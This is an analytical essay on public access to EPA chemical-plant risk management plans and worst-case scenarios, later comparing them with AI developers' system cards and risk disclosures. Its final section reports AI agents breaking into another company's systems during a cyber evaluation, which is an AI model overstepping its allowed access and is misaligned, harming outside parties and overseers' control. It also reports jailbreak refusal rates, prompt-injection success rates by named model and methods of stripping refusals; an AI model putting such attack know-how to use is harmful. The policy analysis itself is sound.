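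Reading rooms can also be too slow in an emergency. In 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey cut off cooling at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, and the company's chief executive said that nothing could prevent an explosion or fire. Someone used the records-request site MuckRock to ask EPA for the plant's risk management plan, including its hazard assessments (*Crosby, TX Arkema Facility's Risk Management Plan*), but the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the consequence analysis. The lawful alternative was a reading room, where EPA needed several days' notice to print and deliver the pages. Officials expected the water to keep workers away from the chemicals for six days, so the worst might well have been over by the time a resident got an appointment.

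*Chronicle* reporters were better prepared because they had already written a series on dangerous plants in the area, partly using information from the Right-to-Know Network, and knew the Crosby plant before the flood. Matt Dempsey, the paper's data editor, said this let them ask more detailed questions at the company's press conference, although Arkema would not give them its updated chemical inventory.

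### What determined people could find

The restriction left several ways to learn about the scenarios, and each gives something different.

The executive summaries are the easiest part of the plans to use, as the *Washington Post* found at Blue Plains. A collection of released plans should include whatever the owners chose to write in their summaries. These help with a plant whose owner was candid, but a ranking based on them would put candid plants at the top and leave out the others.

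Readers could also get analyses from plants that had published their own, but they had to ask each plant for a copy. National counts, such as the 123 plants that could each affect more than a million people, did not include plant names, so residents could not tell from them whether they lived near one.

The Right-to-Know Network went further by relaunching a site that, according to SEJ, showed which cities faced the worst chemical risks and which chemicals were involved, without naming the plants. SEJ told its members that reporters could then easily identify specific plants by using other tools. If a city has only one large chlorine user, for example, that plant is easy to identify. This is the "mosaic" problem that worried EPA and the Department of Justice in 2000, and here a journalists' association was recommending it as a method.

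The Center for Effective Government also published a report on chemical hazards in people's neighbourhoods and an interactive map of where the next disaster like the one in West, Texas, might happen. SEJ recommended both to reporters. A map of plants, chemicals and accidents can be made using only unrestricted records, so work of this kind is not in itself evidence that anyone had collected analyses in the reading rooms.

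Collecting worst-case scenarios in the reading rooms is lawful but slow. A reporter who wanted to rank 150 waterworks in one state would need 15 monthly visits, or 15 colleagues making one visit each. Staff would print 3,000 pages and then shred them. In 2019, the headquarters room's busiest recent year, all its readers together asked for information on 131 plants.

### Whether the database got out

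The number of visits limits how much anyone could have copied by hand. EPA reported about 370 visits from 2013 to 2024. If each visit had covered ten plants and no plant had been viewed twice, visitors would have seen analyses for about 3,700 plants, less than a third of the roughly 12,000 that filed in the second wave. The real number must be much lower, because many regional visitors asked for only one plant.

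This limit leaves out the Department of Justice's rooms and any local plants that visitors read about beyond their ten. It also doesn't cover the early 2000s, when a few hundred visitors a year could have covered most of the country by working together, as Logomasini feared. But a team of that size would have wanted to publish or use the result, and the Right-to-Know Network, the obvious place to publish it, did not have the analyses when the *Chronicle* took over the network.

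A leak from officials would have been far quicker. One disc can hold the analyses for a whole state, already in electronic form, and EPA has sent out such data for more than 20 years. In the early 2000s it handled about 240 requests a year from state officials. Each recipient gets a warning, EPA's *Security Notice* (2013), and must certify that the data are for official use. After that, protection depends on hundreds of offices keeping their copies secure.

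In July 2026, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still directed people who wanted the scenarios to the reading rooms. This fits the evidence from the Right-to-Know Network that the full restricted database had not become public, but EPA would have to keep following the Act even after a leak. Neither source can rule out that someone secretly has a copy.

It is unclear whether the government has ever prosecuted anyone. EPA's filings describe the penalties for false certificates and mention no case, but they are paperwork estimates, which would be unlikely to include one. The arrangements make detection difficult. EPA confirmed in 2006 and again in 2016 that it would not track visitors by name, and none of the filings reports the results of the sample checks that the agencies promised in 2000. With a dozen visits a year, however, one employee could now compare all of EPA's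 sheets in an afternoon.

The small number of visits is good evidence that the reading rooms do not inform the public about chemical hazards on any useful scale. The visits may still be valuable to the dozen people who make them each year and to their readers, but they cannot produce the pressure from neighbours that Congress hoped for. The number is nearly useless as a measure of security, because it would be low whether the identification check had frightened off attackers, no attacker had been interested, or interested attackers had used EPA's published distance tables instead. If the check turned away one dangerous person every ten years, the rooms would have had 120 visits in that time at the present rate, compared with 121 without the check.

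## What happened to the parts of the plans that Congress left public?

The 1999 Act restricted only the offsite consequence analyses and left the rest of each plan public, including the accident history and the prevention and emergency response programmes. EPA began posting this material online in late 1999 but took it down on 20 September 2001, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The plans stayed off EPA's website for more than 22 years, came back in March 2024 and disappeared again in April 2025, though Congress had not extended the Act's restrictions.

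### An emergency measure that lasted

Jim Makris, EPA's emergency coordinator, said he had personally decided to remove the plans. "We have made no decision that it will stay off," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agencies Pull Sensitive Data Off Web* (2001). The White House had issued no general order, but other agencies were making similar choices. The Department of Transportation, for example, withdrew its national pipeline maps. EPA said it would repost the plans in a new form "as soon as possible", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *OMB Watch Lawsuit Nudges EPA Into Release of Chemical Plant Data* (2005).

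EPA officials told federal auditors that they knew of no unauthorized access to the consequence analyses and had taken the plans down because of the greater threat of terrorism (GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003)). Journalists had published local lists of the most dangerous plants, using figures they gathered lawfully in reading rooms. It was reasonable to take the plans down for a few weeks while officials reviewed them, but GAO found the review still going on 18 months later.

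Beyond Pesticides' *Summary of Information Removed from EPA Risk Management Plan Website* (2001) shows that EPA removed even the registration section, which identifies a plant and its location. The executive summaries were a harder case because some described worst-case scenarios. EPA gave two requesters the rest of the unrestricted database after they agreed to leave out the summaries. ISHN reported that EPA also proposed removing all worst-case details from the summaries, which would have eliminated one of the few ways to read a scenario online.

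Some officials went further than headquarters wanted. According to OMB Watch, EPA's Region 7 removed ARCHIE, a program that calculated how a chemical would spread or explode but contained no data on any chemical or plant. Region 7 also removed parts of its contingency plan, while a similar plan for Region 3 stayed online. Two other regional offices began running limited background checks on reading-room visitors, and headquarters advised them not to add safeguards inconsistent with the rule. State and local bodies, which could lawfully share the unrestricted sections with anyone, told the public less after September 2001.

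Copies of the plans stayed online after the plans were removed, because environmental and public interest groups had already downloaded the database and put it on their own websites. EPA officials expected those copies to lose their value as plants filed new plans. Elias Levy of the security company SecurityFocus thought the government would mostly discourage the public, because a determined terrorist would make the extra effort to find the information.

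The reading rooms became busier once the plans were offline. Most of EPA's rooms had no visitors before September 2001, but the agency counted about 180 visits in 2002. Some visitors may have come for information they could previously have read online, though the September 11 attacks had also increased public interest in chemical plants.

### Asking for what was already public

The other way to get plan data was to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. By March 2003, EPA had received 18 written or emailed requests from the public, 14 of them after the attacks, and had answered them all. But it refused to release the updated plans that OMB Watch requested that year until the group sued in June 2005.

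The group's Right-to-Know Network then posted plans for more than 18,000 plants, according to OMB Watch's *Right-To-Know Advocates Win Battle for Access to Chemical Security Data* (2005). These were the first new plans it had posted since the attacks. EPA never had to defend its refusal in court, so the case set no precedent about how quickly or in what form the agency must release the plans.

A copy obtained by request starts going out of date immediately. Requests also suit people who already know what to ask for. A resident who doesn't know the local waterworks has chlorine is unlikely to write to Washington about it, but might come across the information on a website.

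In January 2021, EPA's website still told readers to visit reading rooms, contact state and local bodies or submit a written request. When the Center for Public Integrity asked why the plans had been offline since 2001, an EPA spokesman cited the fear that people would search the consequence analyses anonymously. That explained why EPA withheld the restricted sections, which it had never posted in full, but not why it withheld the sections Congress had left public.

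### Letting the public ask the plants

EPA next tried to make plants inform the public directly. In January 2017 it issued a rule that followed an executive order on chemical safety, which President Obama had signed in August 2013, a few months after the explosion in West, Texas. The rule required plants to give specified information about their chemical hazards to anyone who asked, within 45 days of the request. Plants also had to advertise, on a website or by similar means, what people could ask for, and to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.

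EPA's stated reason was that residents and first responders needed the information to protect themselves. It also cited two studies suggesting that people who know what chemicals local plants hold make better decisions about property and emergency resources.

EPA received two petitions from industry and one from a group of states to reconsider the rule, and the new administration agreed in March 2017. In 2018, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down its first attempt to delay the rule. In December 2019, before plants had to comply with most of the rule, EPA repealed the right to request information. It still required public meetings, but only after accidents with effects beyond the plant's boundary.

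EPA gave security as the main reason. The 2017 rule would have let people anonymously obtain a plant's hazard information from a single source, and owners could not have screened them. EPA relied on the Department of Justice's concern in 2000 about separate pieces of information being combined, and on the Department's report that the US Special Operations Command considered response-plan information useful for selecting targets. Response plans are outside the restricted sections, so EPA was applying the Department's reasoning to information that the 1999 Act had left public.

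EPA accepted that people could still get most of the same facts elsewhere, but it saw a benefit in making them identify themselves. Reading rooms ask for photo identification, and a freedom-of-information request needs a name and a US address. The request requirement is a weak check because, as the agencies had noted in 2000, a requester can give a false address.

The argument about a single source has a similar problem. EPA told critics that anyone who obtained a plant's risk management plan would already have most of what the 2017 rule offered. If so, the plan is already a single source. The repeal mainly added delay and some chance that requesters would give their real names.

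Trade associations supported the repeal. They said that databases would let attackers look for the most vulnerable sites, and that lay readers might not understand technical information or might find it needlessly alarming. One argued that plants could be trusted to decide what to disclose and when.

Opponents answered that the released information would make little difference to terrorists. A professional engineer pointed out that the 1999 Act, not the 2017 rule, governed the sensitive part of the plans. An advocacy group cited testimony in which a chemical company admitted abusing security laws to hide information about a deadly accident.

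Several commenters objected to EPA's reliance on the reading rooms. A state official told the agency that interns for New York's attorney general had needed more than three weeks to get in. Other groups said that people had to travel to the rooms and that it was hard to find a plant's identification number, which they needed before they could ask for its plan. These complaints were stronger for the unrestricted sections than for the scenarios, because Congress had never asked people to visit a federal building to read unrestricted information such as a plant's accident history.

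### Six miles

The 2024 rule restored the right to request information from a plant, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of it. EPA chose that radius because 90 per cent of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are six miles or less. Plants would have to answer in more than one language on request and keep a record of requesters for five years.

EPA also had to explain why security no longer outweighed disclosure. It cited two studies of deliberate attacks and releases, including one that found no terrorist attack on process industries in North America since the 1970s. The studies were weak evidence for predicting the effect of disclosure, because the plans had been off EPA's website for most of the years since they were first filed.

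A single six-mile radius fits some plants badly. The waterworks' worst case reaches 1.3 miles in built-up terrain, so the rule would give a right to information across an area about 21 times the size of its worst-case circle. If another plant's worst case reached 14 miles, the six-mile radius would cover less than a fifth of its circle. People living in the rest would have no right to ask unless they worked or spent time within six miles of the plant. The rule therefore left out the largest share of the area around the plants with the longest reach, although people far from those plants also face lower concentrations if a release happens.

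In one respect, the limit on the unrestricted facts was stricter than Part 1400's rules for the worst-case scenarios. Part 1400 lets a resident of Maine read the scenario for a plant in Texas as one of the ten allowed that month, but the 2024 rule did not let that resident require the plant to send its accident history.

Plants did not have to start answering these requests until May 2027. In the meantime EPA opened a much broader route of its own.

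### The Public Data Tool

When EPA proposed the 2024 rule, it acknowledged that it had been restricting access to the whole database, although the 1999 Act restricts only part of it. It also saw a legal problem under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to publish records electronically once people have requested them three or more times and are likely to ask again. The risk management plans plausibly met that test.

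The Public Data Tool went online on 1 March 2024 and let anyone browse nearly 12,000 plants as a list or on a map. For each plant, it gave the address, parent company, chemical names, programme level and local emergency planning committee. It also gave the accident history, including the causes, the effects on and off the site, and any changes the plant made afterwards. EPA left out the consequence analyses and any ranking based on them. A neighbour of the waterworks could learn that it held chlorine and whether it had had an accident, but not that a release might reach 1.3 miles.

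On 30 January 2025, the American Chemistry Council, the American Petroleum Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations asked the new EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin, to shut the tool down immediately. They argued that it gave anyone with an internet connection sensitive information about thousands of plants. They added that more than 90 per cent of the chemicals in the Risk Management Program were also on a Department of Homeland Security list of chemicals that people might misuse.

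The second point shows that the chemicals are dangerous, which nobody disputed. It is weaker evidence that a map of them would help an attacker. The map did make one step easier by putting plants, chemicals and addresses from the whole country in one place, the kind of aggregation the Department of Justice had worried about in 2000. But it lacked the distances and populations, which the Department had ranked as the most dangerous items.

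EPA shut the tool down late on Friday 18 April 2025, eleven weeks after the request. The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reported that staff at Coming Clean, an environmental health group, had used it that morning. EPA could remove the tool without changing any regulation because none had required it.

Six days later, environmental groups and two large unions, the United Auto Workers and the United Steelworkers, asked EPA to restore it. Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) argued that the data were "neither proprietary nor security sensitive", as Congress and EPA had shown by making them public. It also noted that many companies already posted safety sheets for their chemicals, and that the tool cost plants nothing because EPA ran it.

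The groups were right that EPA had no power under the 1999 Act to keep these sections secret, but that doesn't mean Congress had judged them harmless. Congress dealt with the sections that had alarmed the FBI and left the rest under the existing rule that plans were public. The groups' stronger argument was that the most durable security comes from reducing the hazard itself, for example through safer designs.

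### The proposal of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to bring the tool back in a reduced form and write it into the regulations. Users could search only by county or plant name, with no map. For each plant, the tool would show chemical names, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency response information and scheduled exercises. In exchange, plants would no longer have to answer requests from people within six miles, which EPA estimated would save them $12.8 million a year in total.

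EPA's reasons for restoring the tool were close to those its critics had given in 2019. It called reading rooms "an inefficient way to access information" that Congress had chosen not to restrict, because even large states have few of them, generally far from the communities at risk. It also knew of no new data linking public access to more crime or deliberate releases. Local committees could not make up for the poor access everywhere. In a 2023 survey, states reported 2,554 active committees and about 1,236, almost a third of the total, that were inactive or of unknown status.

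EPA also misstated the reading-room quota, giving it as ten plants a year, the limit that the agencies had rejected in 2000.

The two changes to the tool would affect some people more than others, and removing the map would slow a casual browser more than a capable attacker. Someone searching for the waterworks by name would lose nothing. Someone living near a county line would have to think to search the next county too, because a gas cloud can cross the line. The map would have shown a plant there at once. Someone trying to list every plant in the country would have to search more than 3,000 counties, which would be tedious by hand but easy with a short computer program, unless EPA blocked automated searches.

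EPA also asked for comments on two alternatives. It could keep the reduced tool without writing it into the regulations, or close it permanently and go back to reading rooms, local bodies and freedom-of-information requests. EPA conceded that closing the tool might leave communities and emergency responders without critical information, and repeated its earlier warning that closure could break the law on frequently requested records.

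The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics and non-profit staff that archives government data, opposed the changes. In its comment, *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026), it objected that EPA was asking people to judge a smaller tool while the original was offline, so they could not compare the two. It calculated that the $12.8 million came to $1,112 a year for each of 11,510 plants, which it called negligible compared with the companies' revenue.

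EPA's own figures suggest that this burden is light even for small plants, which could struggle with a cost that looks low on average. The agency expected the entire proposal to save the 590 affected small local governments an average of $2,150 over ten years, or $215 a year.

Chernila and Pacenza also argued that a release cannot be "catastrophic enough" to attract terrorists and yet not serious enough for neighbours to know about. This is a good answer to anyone who says residents don't need the information, but it doesn't settle how to give it to them, since one form of access can inform neighbours while being less useful to strangers. They also asked EPA to restore the full tool or provide "irrefutable evidence" that it would do more harm than good. Attacks on chemical plants are too rare for anyone to meet that standard.

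The comment's best example was an explosion in March 2026 at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The refinery's plan had gone offline with the tool. But the comment's discussion of the explosion links to a Texas plan in the Initiative's online archive. Outside groups had saved copies of the plans before the shutdown, as they had in 2001. Anyone who knew about the archive, including an attacker, could still read the old plans, while other residents found only a notice on EPA's website.

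EPA accepted comments on its proposed rule until 11 May 2026. On 22 July, no final rule had appeared, and EPA's page on access to the plans still described the tool as offline while the agency "evaluates and makes enhancements". Industry groups had sued over the 2024 rule, and community groups, states and the United Steelworkers had joined the case to defend it (see Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections*). The 2024 rule did not require the tool, so upholding the rule in court would not put the tool back online.

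### How a narrow restriction spread

Congress restricted sections 2 to 5 of the plans, but officials decided how the public received the rest. The Clean Air Act had made the whole plan public without specifying a website, an office or a deadline. A cautious official could therefore take the unrestricted parts offline and still say they were available to anyone who asked.

The reading rooms made this easier. They were set up for the consequence analyses, but staff would also print the other sections, so EPA could say the public already had a way to see them. Visitors then had to make appointments and pass identity checks, which Congress had never required for those sections. By 2019 EPA was citing the identity checks as an advantage.

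The incentives also favoured withholding. An official who disclosed a restricted analysis risked a criminal fine, and one who posted an unrestricted plan might be blamed if an attacker used it. The 1999 Act set no penalty for withholding too much. Someone could sue under the Freedom of Information Act, as OMB Watch did, but its suit took two years and produced one set of plans. Officials could withhold too much without acting in bad faith, and their caution in September 2001 was understandable.

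The executive summaries made it harder to separate the scenarios from the rest of the plans. EPA could have removed the passages about scenarios, or asked owners to rewrite them, and left the accident histories online. Checking 15,000 summaries would have taken more work than taking down the whole database, which one person could do.

The 2026 proposal would widen access compared with an empty web page but narrow it compared with the tool that EPA had run a year earlier, so the starting point affected how the change looked. EPA presented the limits on searching as a balance between openness and security, but they applied to information that Congress had already decided to leave public.

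Written rules protected access better than agency practice did, even for the more sensitive material. When two regional offices tried to add background checks for people reading the scenarios, headquarters could cite Part 1400 and tell them not to. No similar rule protected the plans when Makris removed them in 2001, or the tool when EPA closed it in 2025. Writing the tool into the regulations, as EPA's main proposal would do, could therefore matter more to residents than keeping the map. A later administration could still repeal the requirement, but it would have to publish its reasons and take comments first, as EPA did in 2019.

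## How closely does AI risk information resemble a worst-case scenario?

Congress was able to restrict sections 2 to 5 of a risk management plan because EPA's form already kept the consequence analysis separate from the rest of the plan. AI developers have no common form. They describe a new model's dangers in a system card, a long public document whose contents each company largely chooses. The same page can contain both a finding about how dangerous the model is and a clue about how to misuse it.

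System cards and related reports cover at least five kinds of information. The table pairs each with its closest counterpart in the chemical rules. The pairings are inferred from the documents' contents, and some fit better than others.

| AI risk information | Nearest chemical counterpart | Where the public finds the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| That a model has reached a danger threshold | That a plant holds more than the threshold amount of a listed chemical | In the unrestricted part of the plan |
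| How much harm the model could do | Worst-case distance and number of residents | In a federal reading room |
| The test tasks | EPA's distance tables (a poor match) | In EPA's published guidance |
| The methods used to draw out the ability | Ways of causing a release | Nowhere in the plan |
| Weaknesses in the safeguards | For past failures, the accident history; for open ones, tank locations and security details | Accident history in the unrestricted part; the rest nowhere in the plan |

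Only the estimate of harm closely resembles a worst-case scenario, and developers publish it much less precisely than chemical plants do.

### Reaching a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it only if it could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

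OpenAI made a similar announcement about cyberattacks on 1 September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model to reach that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

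These announcements resemble the public record that a waterworks holds more than the threshold amount of chlorine. They show that a hazard exists and which precautions the company thinks it requires, but not how far the harm could reach. An attacker might conclude from them that the model is worth trying, but the developer's advertising of the model's coding or research skills would suggest the same thing.

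Anthropic (2026) also explained in general terms, in the summaries on its Transparency Hub, why Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2. Expert testers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Outside scientists can use these reasons to question Anthropic's judgement, while an attacker learns mainly that they would still need an expert.

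### Estimating the harm

An equivalent of the worst-case scenario for misuse of an AI model would need three quantities:

extra harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

If 200 people attempted an attack, and the model raised their chance of success from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, we would expect two more successful attacks. These numbers are invented, because nobody has good figures for the number of attempts or for the chance of success with or without the model.

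Developers' tests mostly measure the part in brackets, and they do so indirectly. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial could show whether the model improved a written plan, but not whether anyone could carry it out. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed in July 2025.

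Published estimates of harm are therefore mostly in words rather than numbers. In its system card for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic judged to be below CB-2, Anthropic wrote that the version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It did not estimate the distance the harm could reach or the population within that distance, as a chemical plant's worst-case scenario does.

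Like EPA's calculation, Anthropic's testing for these thresholds also assesses what could happen if protections failed. A plant's worst case excludes active safeguards, such as automatic shut-off valves, and Anthropic tests without the extra safeguards in its products.

But the errors tend to run in opposite directions. EPA's assumptions about weather and the speed of release usually exaggerate how far a gas would travel, while a test of an AI model can miss an ability because the testers did not find a good way to draw it out. Developers can compensate by assuming that a model has reached a threshold when they are unsure. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether any model had reached CB-1, but it treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached it.

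More precise estimates of AI risk would probably help attackers less than the worst-case distances for chemical plants would. A list of distances helps an attacker choose among thousands of plants, but an overall figure for one model would only help an attacker decide whether to use it. The risk would grow if a developer broke the estimate down by type of weapon or stage of the work, because an attacker could then see where the model would help most.

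### Tasks, scores and methods

The test tasks have no good chemical counterpart. EPA could publish its distance tables without making them less accurate, because publication doesn't change how chlorine spreads. But an AI model may have learned the answers to a published test during training, in which case its score partly measures memory.

OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but the company was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from flaws that had become public more recently. Contamination would give developers a reason to keep some tasks private even if there were no attackers. In biology they have a second reason, since the tasks and model answers may contain dangerous knowledge.

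Neither reason extends easily to the scores. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's brief account of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned a test but withheld the result. He found several similar omissions in Anthropic's 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5, though he thought that card much better overall. A score can be sensitive, for example if it shows that a model is good at a particular step in making a weapon. But a developer that publishes only the name of a test does much the same as EPA, whose rule allowed it to post the name of the computer model a plant used but not the distance the model calculated.

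The methods testers use to draw out a model's ability are closer to instructions for opening a valve than to a worst-case scenario. They may include the wording of requests, the tools connected to the model, and extra training that removes its tendency to refuse. Someone who wants to misuse a model could copy these methods directly. The chemical plants' plans never contained such instructions, as Representative Brown pointed out in 1999, so Congress did not have to decide how to handle them.

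Outsiders need to know something about the methods, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried. They can learn a good deal without seeing the steps. The description of Anthropic's trial gives the size of the groups, the time they had and who graded their work. A critic can use this to object that eight people over two days is a small test, but the details offer nothing useful to someone trying to obtain a weapon.

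### Weaknesses in the safeguards

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for conversations about biological weapons had been off for 11 months on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models' answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of their alerts for about 50,000 contractors. Many of the companies that recruited them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

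Anthropic had another of its models check the old conversations, and that model flagged 1,197. The company's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because other failures of this kind might exist.

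This closely resembles the accident history in a chemical plant's plan. The gap no longer existed by the time Anthropic published the information, so an attacker could do little with it. The public learned how well the company's precautions had worked in practice, which the thresholds could not have shown.

An unfixed weakness in an AI model is more like an unlocked gate at a chemical plant than a worst-case scenario. Developers can publish how common such weaknesses are without describing them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures show buyers and regulators that Astra is harder to misuse, without showing which requests got through.

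In 2000 the Department of Justice ranked safeguards as the least sensitive of its three main groups of information and consequences as the most sensitive. For AI, the order should probably be reversed, because an attacker can easily find a powerful model but still has to get past its safeguards.

The flaws that a model discovers in other people's software are also highly sensitive. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI told the public that the flaws existed and said it was reporting the details to the people who maintain the software. A chemical plant can similarly tell the town that a hazard exists but show only the fire crew where it is.

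### A plant has neighbours

The chemical rules give special rights to people who live or work near a plant. A hosted AI model has no comparable group of neighbours, because people can use it from almost anywhere. The victim of a cyberattack that uses it may live on another continent and never have heard of the developer.

The intended readers of AI risk information are therefore harder to identify. A neighbour of the waterworks can press for smaller cylinders, learn how to shelter from a gas cloud, or move. Someone who reads that a model is at CB-1 can do almost nothing to protect himself. The people who can act on specific information are mostly specialists, such as those who maintain software, run hospital networks or plan for epidemics. Everyone else can use the information mainly as voters or legislators, to decide what rules developers should follow.

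Customers have more power over AI developers than over water utilities, since they can often switch to another company's model. But customers are not necessarily the people at risk. A company that buys a coding assistant might prefer one with weaker safeguards, because false alarms interrupt its work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards could stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

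AI has something like a plant site, because a model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI says severe cyber harm could come from malicious people using a model or from the model taking unauthorized actions on its own. Unauthorized actions can happen during development. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. But the risk reached outsiders through the internet, so it did not depend on how close they were to OpenAI's offices.

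### Whose method?

Two engineers who apply EPA's tables to the same tank of chlorine should get the same distance, so local committees can compare plants even though the distances are rough.

AI developers choose both their thresholds and their tests. There is no way to convert Anthropic's CB-1 into a level of OpenAI's framework, and the expert judgement behind a threshold is hard to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic had relied on labour-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of came from a May 2026 system card, more than three months before the release of Mythos 5.1. Checking the result would require similar experts and a version of the model without its safeguards.

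Developers can also reword a threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies, records a change to the definition of CB-2 that Anthropic called a clarification. The threshold had focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new version, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

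Significantly helping a capable group is a lower bar than replacing its best scientist, so a model like Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under the old wording but not under the new one. Without Anthropic's full reasoning, it is impossible to say whether Mythos 5 did. The chemical programme has a similar weakness. If EPA counted all the chlorine containers at the waterworks together, the worst-case circle would grow even though nothing at the site had changed. But EPA would have to propose that change publicly and apply it to every plant, whereas a developer can redefine its own threshold.

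A company also has mixed incentives when it sets its own thresholds. Crossing one may require costly safeguards and delay a release, just as a longer worst-case distance can bring a chemical plant more duties. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced that their own models crossed thresholds, sometimes on uncertain evidence, so companies do not always act on the incentive to stay below them.

### Facts that expire

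Chemical plants generally recalculate their worst cases every five years, and the result may stay the same for decades if the tank is unchanged. Anthropic has committed to publishing its risk reports every three to six months, and even that can be slow. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk of the model acting in unintended ways as "very low", relying on its earlier assessment of a more capable model. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity testing.

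OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed just as quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It made the Critical designation 25 days later and released the model two days after that. OpenAI (2026) updated some alignment results in Astra's system card on 22 September.

Short-lived facts are easier to publish safely, because a developer can fix a weakness before describing it. The owner of a waterworks cannot do the same with the distance a chemical release could travel from a tank that will stand for thirty years. But waiting also makes the information much less useful to the public. The Freedom of Information Act dispute over the chemical plans took about two years, and during a similar delay newer AI models would have replaced several generations of older ones.

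Some AI risk information lasts much longer. A method of drawing out a dangerous ability may work on later models, and knowledge about making a weapon remains usable after a developer retires the model that supplied it. A capability also persists when a new model takes the lead. In October 2026 Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as having reached CB-1 too. Several models were at that level by then, so an announcement that some model had reached it was less useful to an attacker, but the hazard had spread to a cheaper product.

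### Finding a target and trying it

The Department of Justice feared that an outsider would sort 15,000 plants by the number of people nearby. Aggregated information would be much less useful to an attacker choosing an AI model, because there are only a few leading developers, they advertise their best models, and the attacker can type in a request and see what happens.

In a report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic described attempts to misuse its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could support biological weapons. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* recounts one case in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Only one of the reported cases, an attempt to copy a model's capabilities, involved the newer and more powerful Fable and Mythos models. The report can't rule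 out that misusers seek out the most dangerous models, because Anthropic could report only the cases it detected, and Fable and Mythos were available for only part of the period.

Trying the model repeatedly also changes the meaning of a success rate. If every harmful request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra's own refusals, ten requests would give an attacker about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success:

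1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a single answer may be useless. But it explains why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone, and also adds filters outside the model and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

One way aggregation could still matter is by allowing safeguards to be compared. Anthropic publishes a chart of how well its own models and some competitors' resist hidden instructions that an attacker might plant in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. The chart uses a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 83.2 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1 per cent against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 per cent against Opus 5.5. The chart therefore ranks named products by weakness.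 The 1999 Act forbids officials to publish a national ranking of plants from the restricted analyses, because it would help attackers choose targets. The AI ranking could also help attackers choose, but buyers can use it to avoid weak products, and it gives developers a reason to improve.

The other case is a collection of unrepaired software flaws that an advanced model has found. An attacker would be choosing among thousands of targets, and a searchable list would save him most of the work. Such a list would resemble EPA's restricted database far more than any list of AI models does. It would be worse in one respect, because each entry would describe a way to break in, which the chemical plans never did.

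Anonymity also matters, but mainly when people use a model. Anyone can read a system card anonymously, as they could the old EPA website. Someone who uses a hosted model usually has an account, and the developer can monitor the requests. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check users' identities before giving them access to some capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic plans to give verified cybersecurity professionals broader access to Opus 5.5, and biological researchers can apply for access through another programme. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

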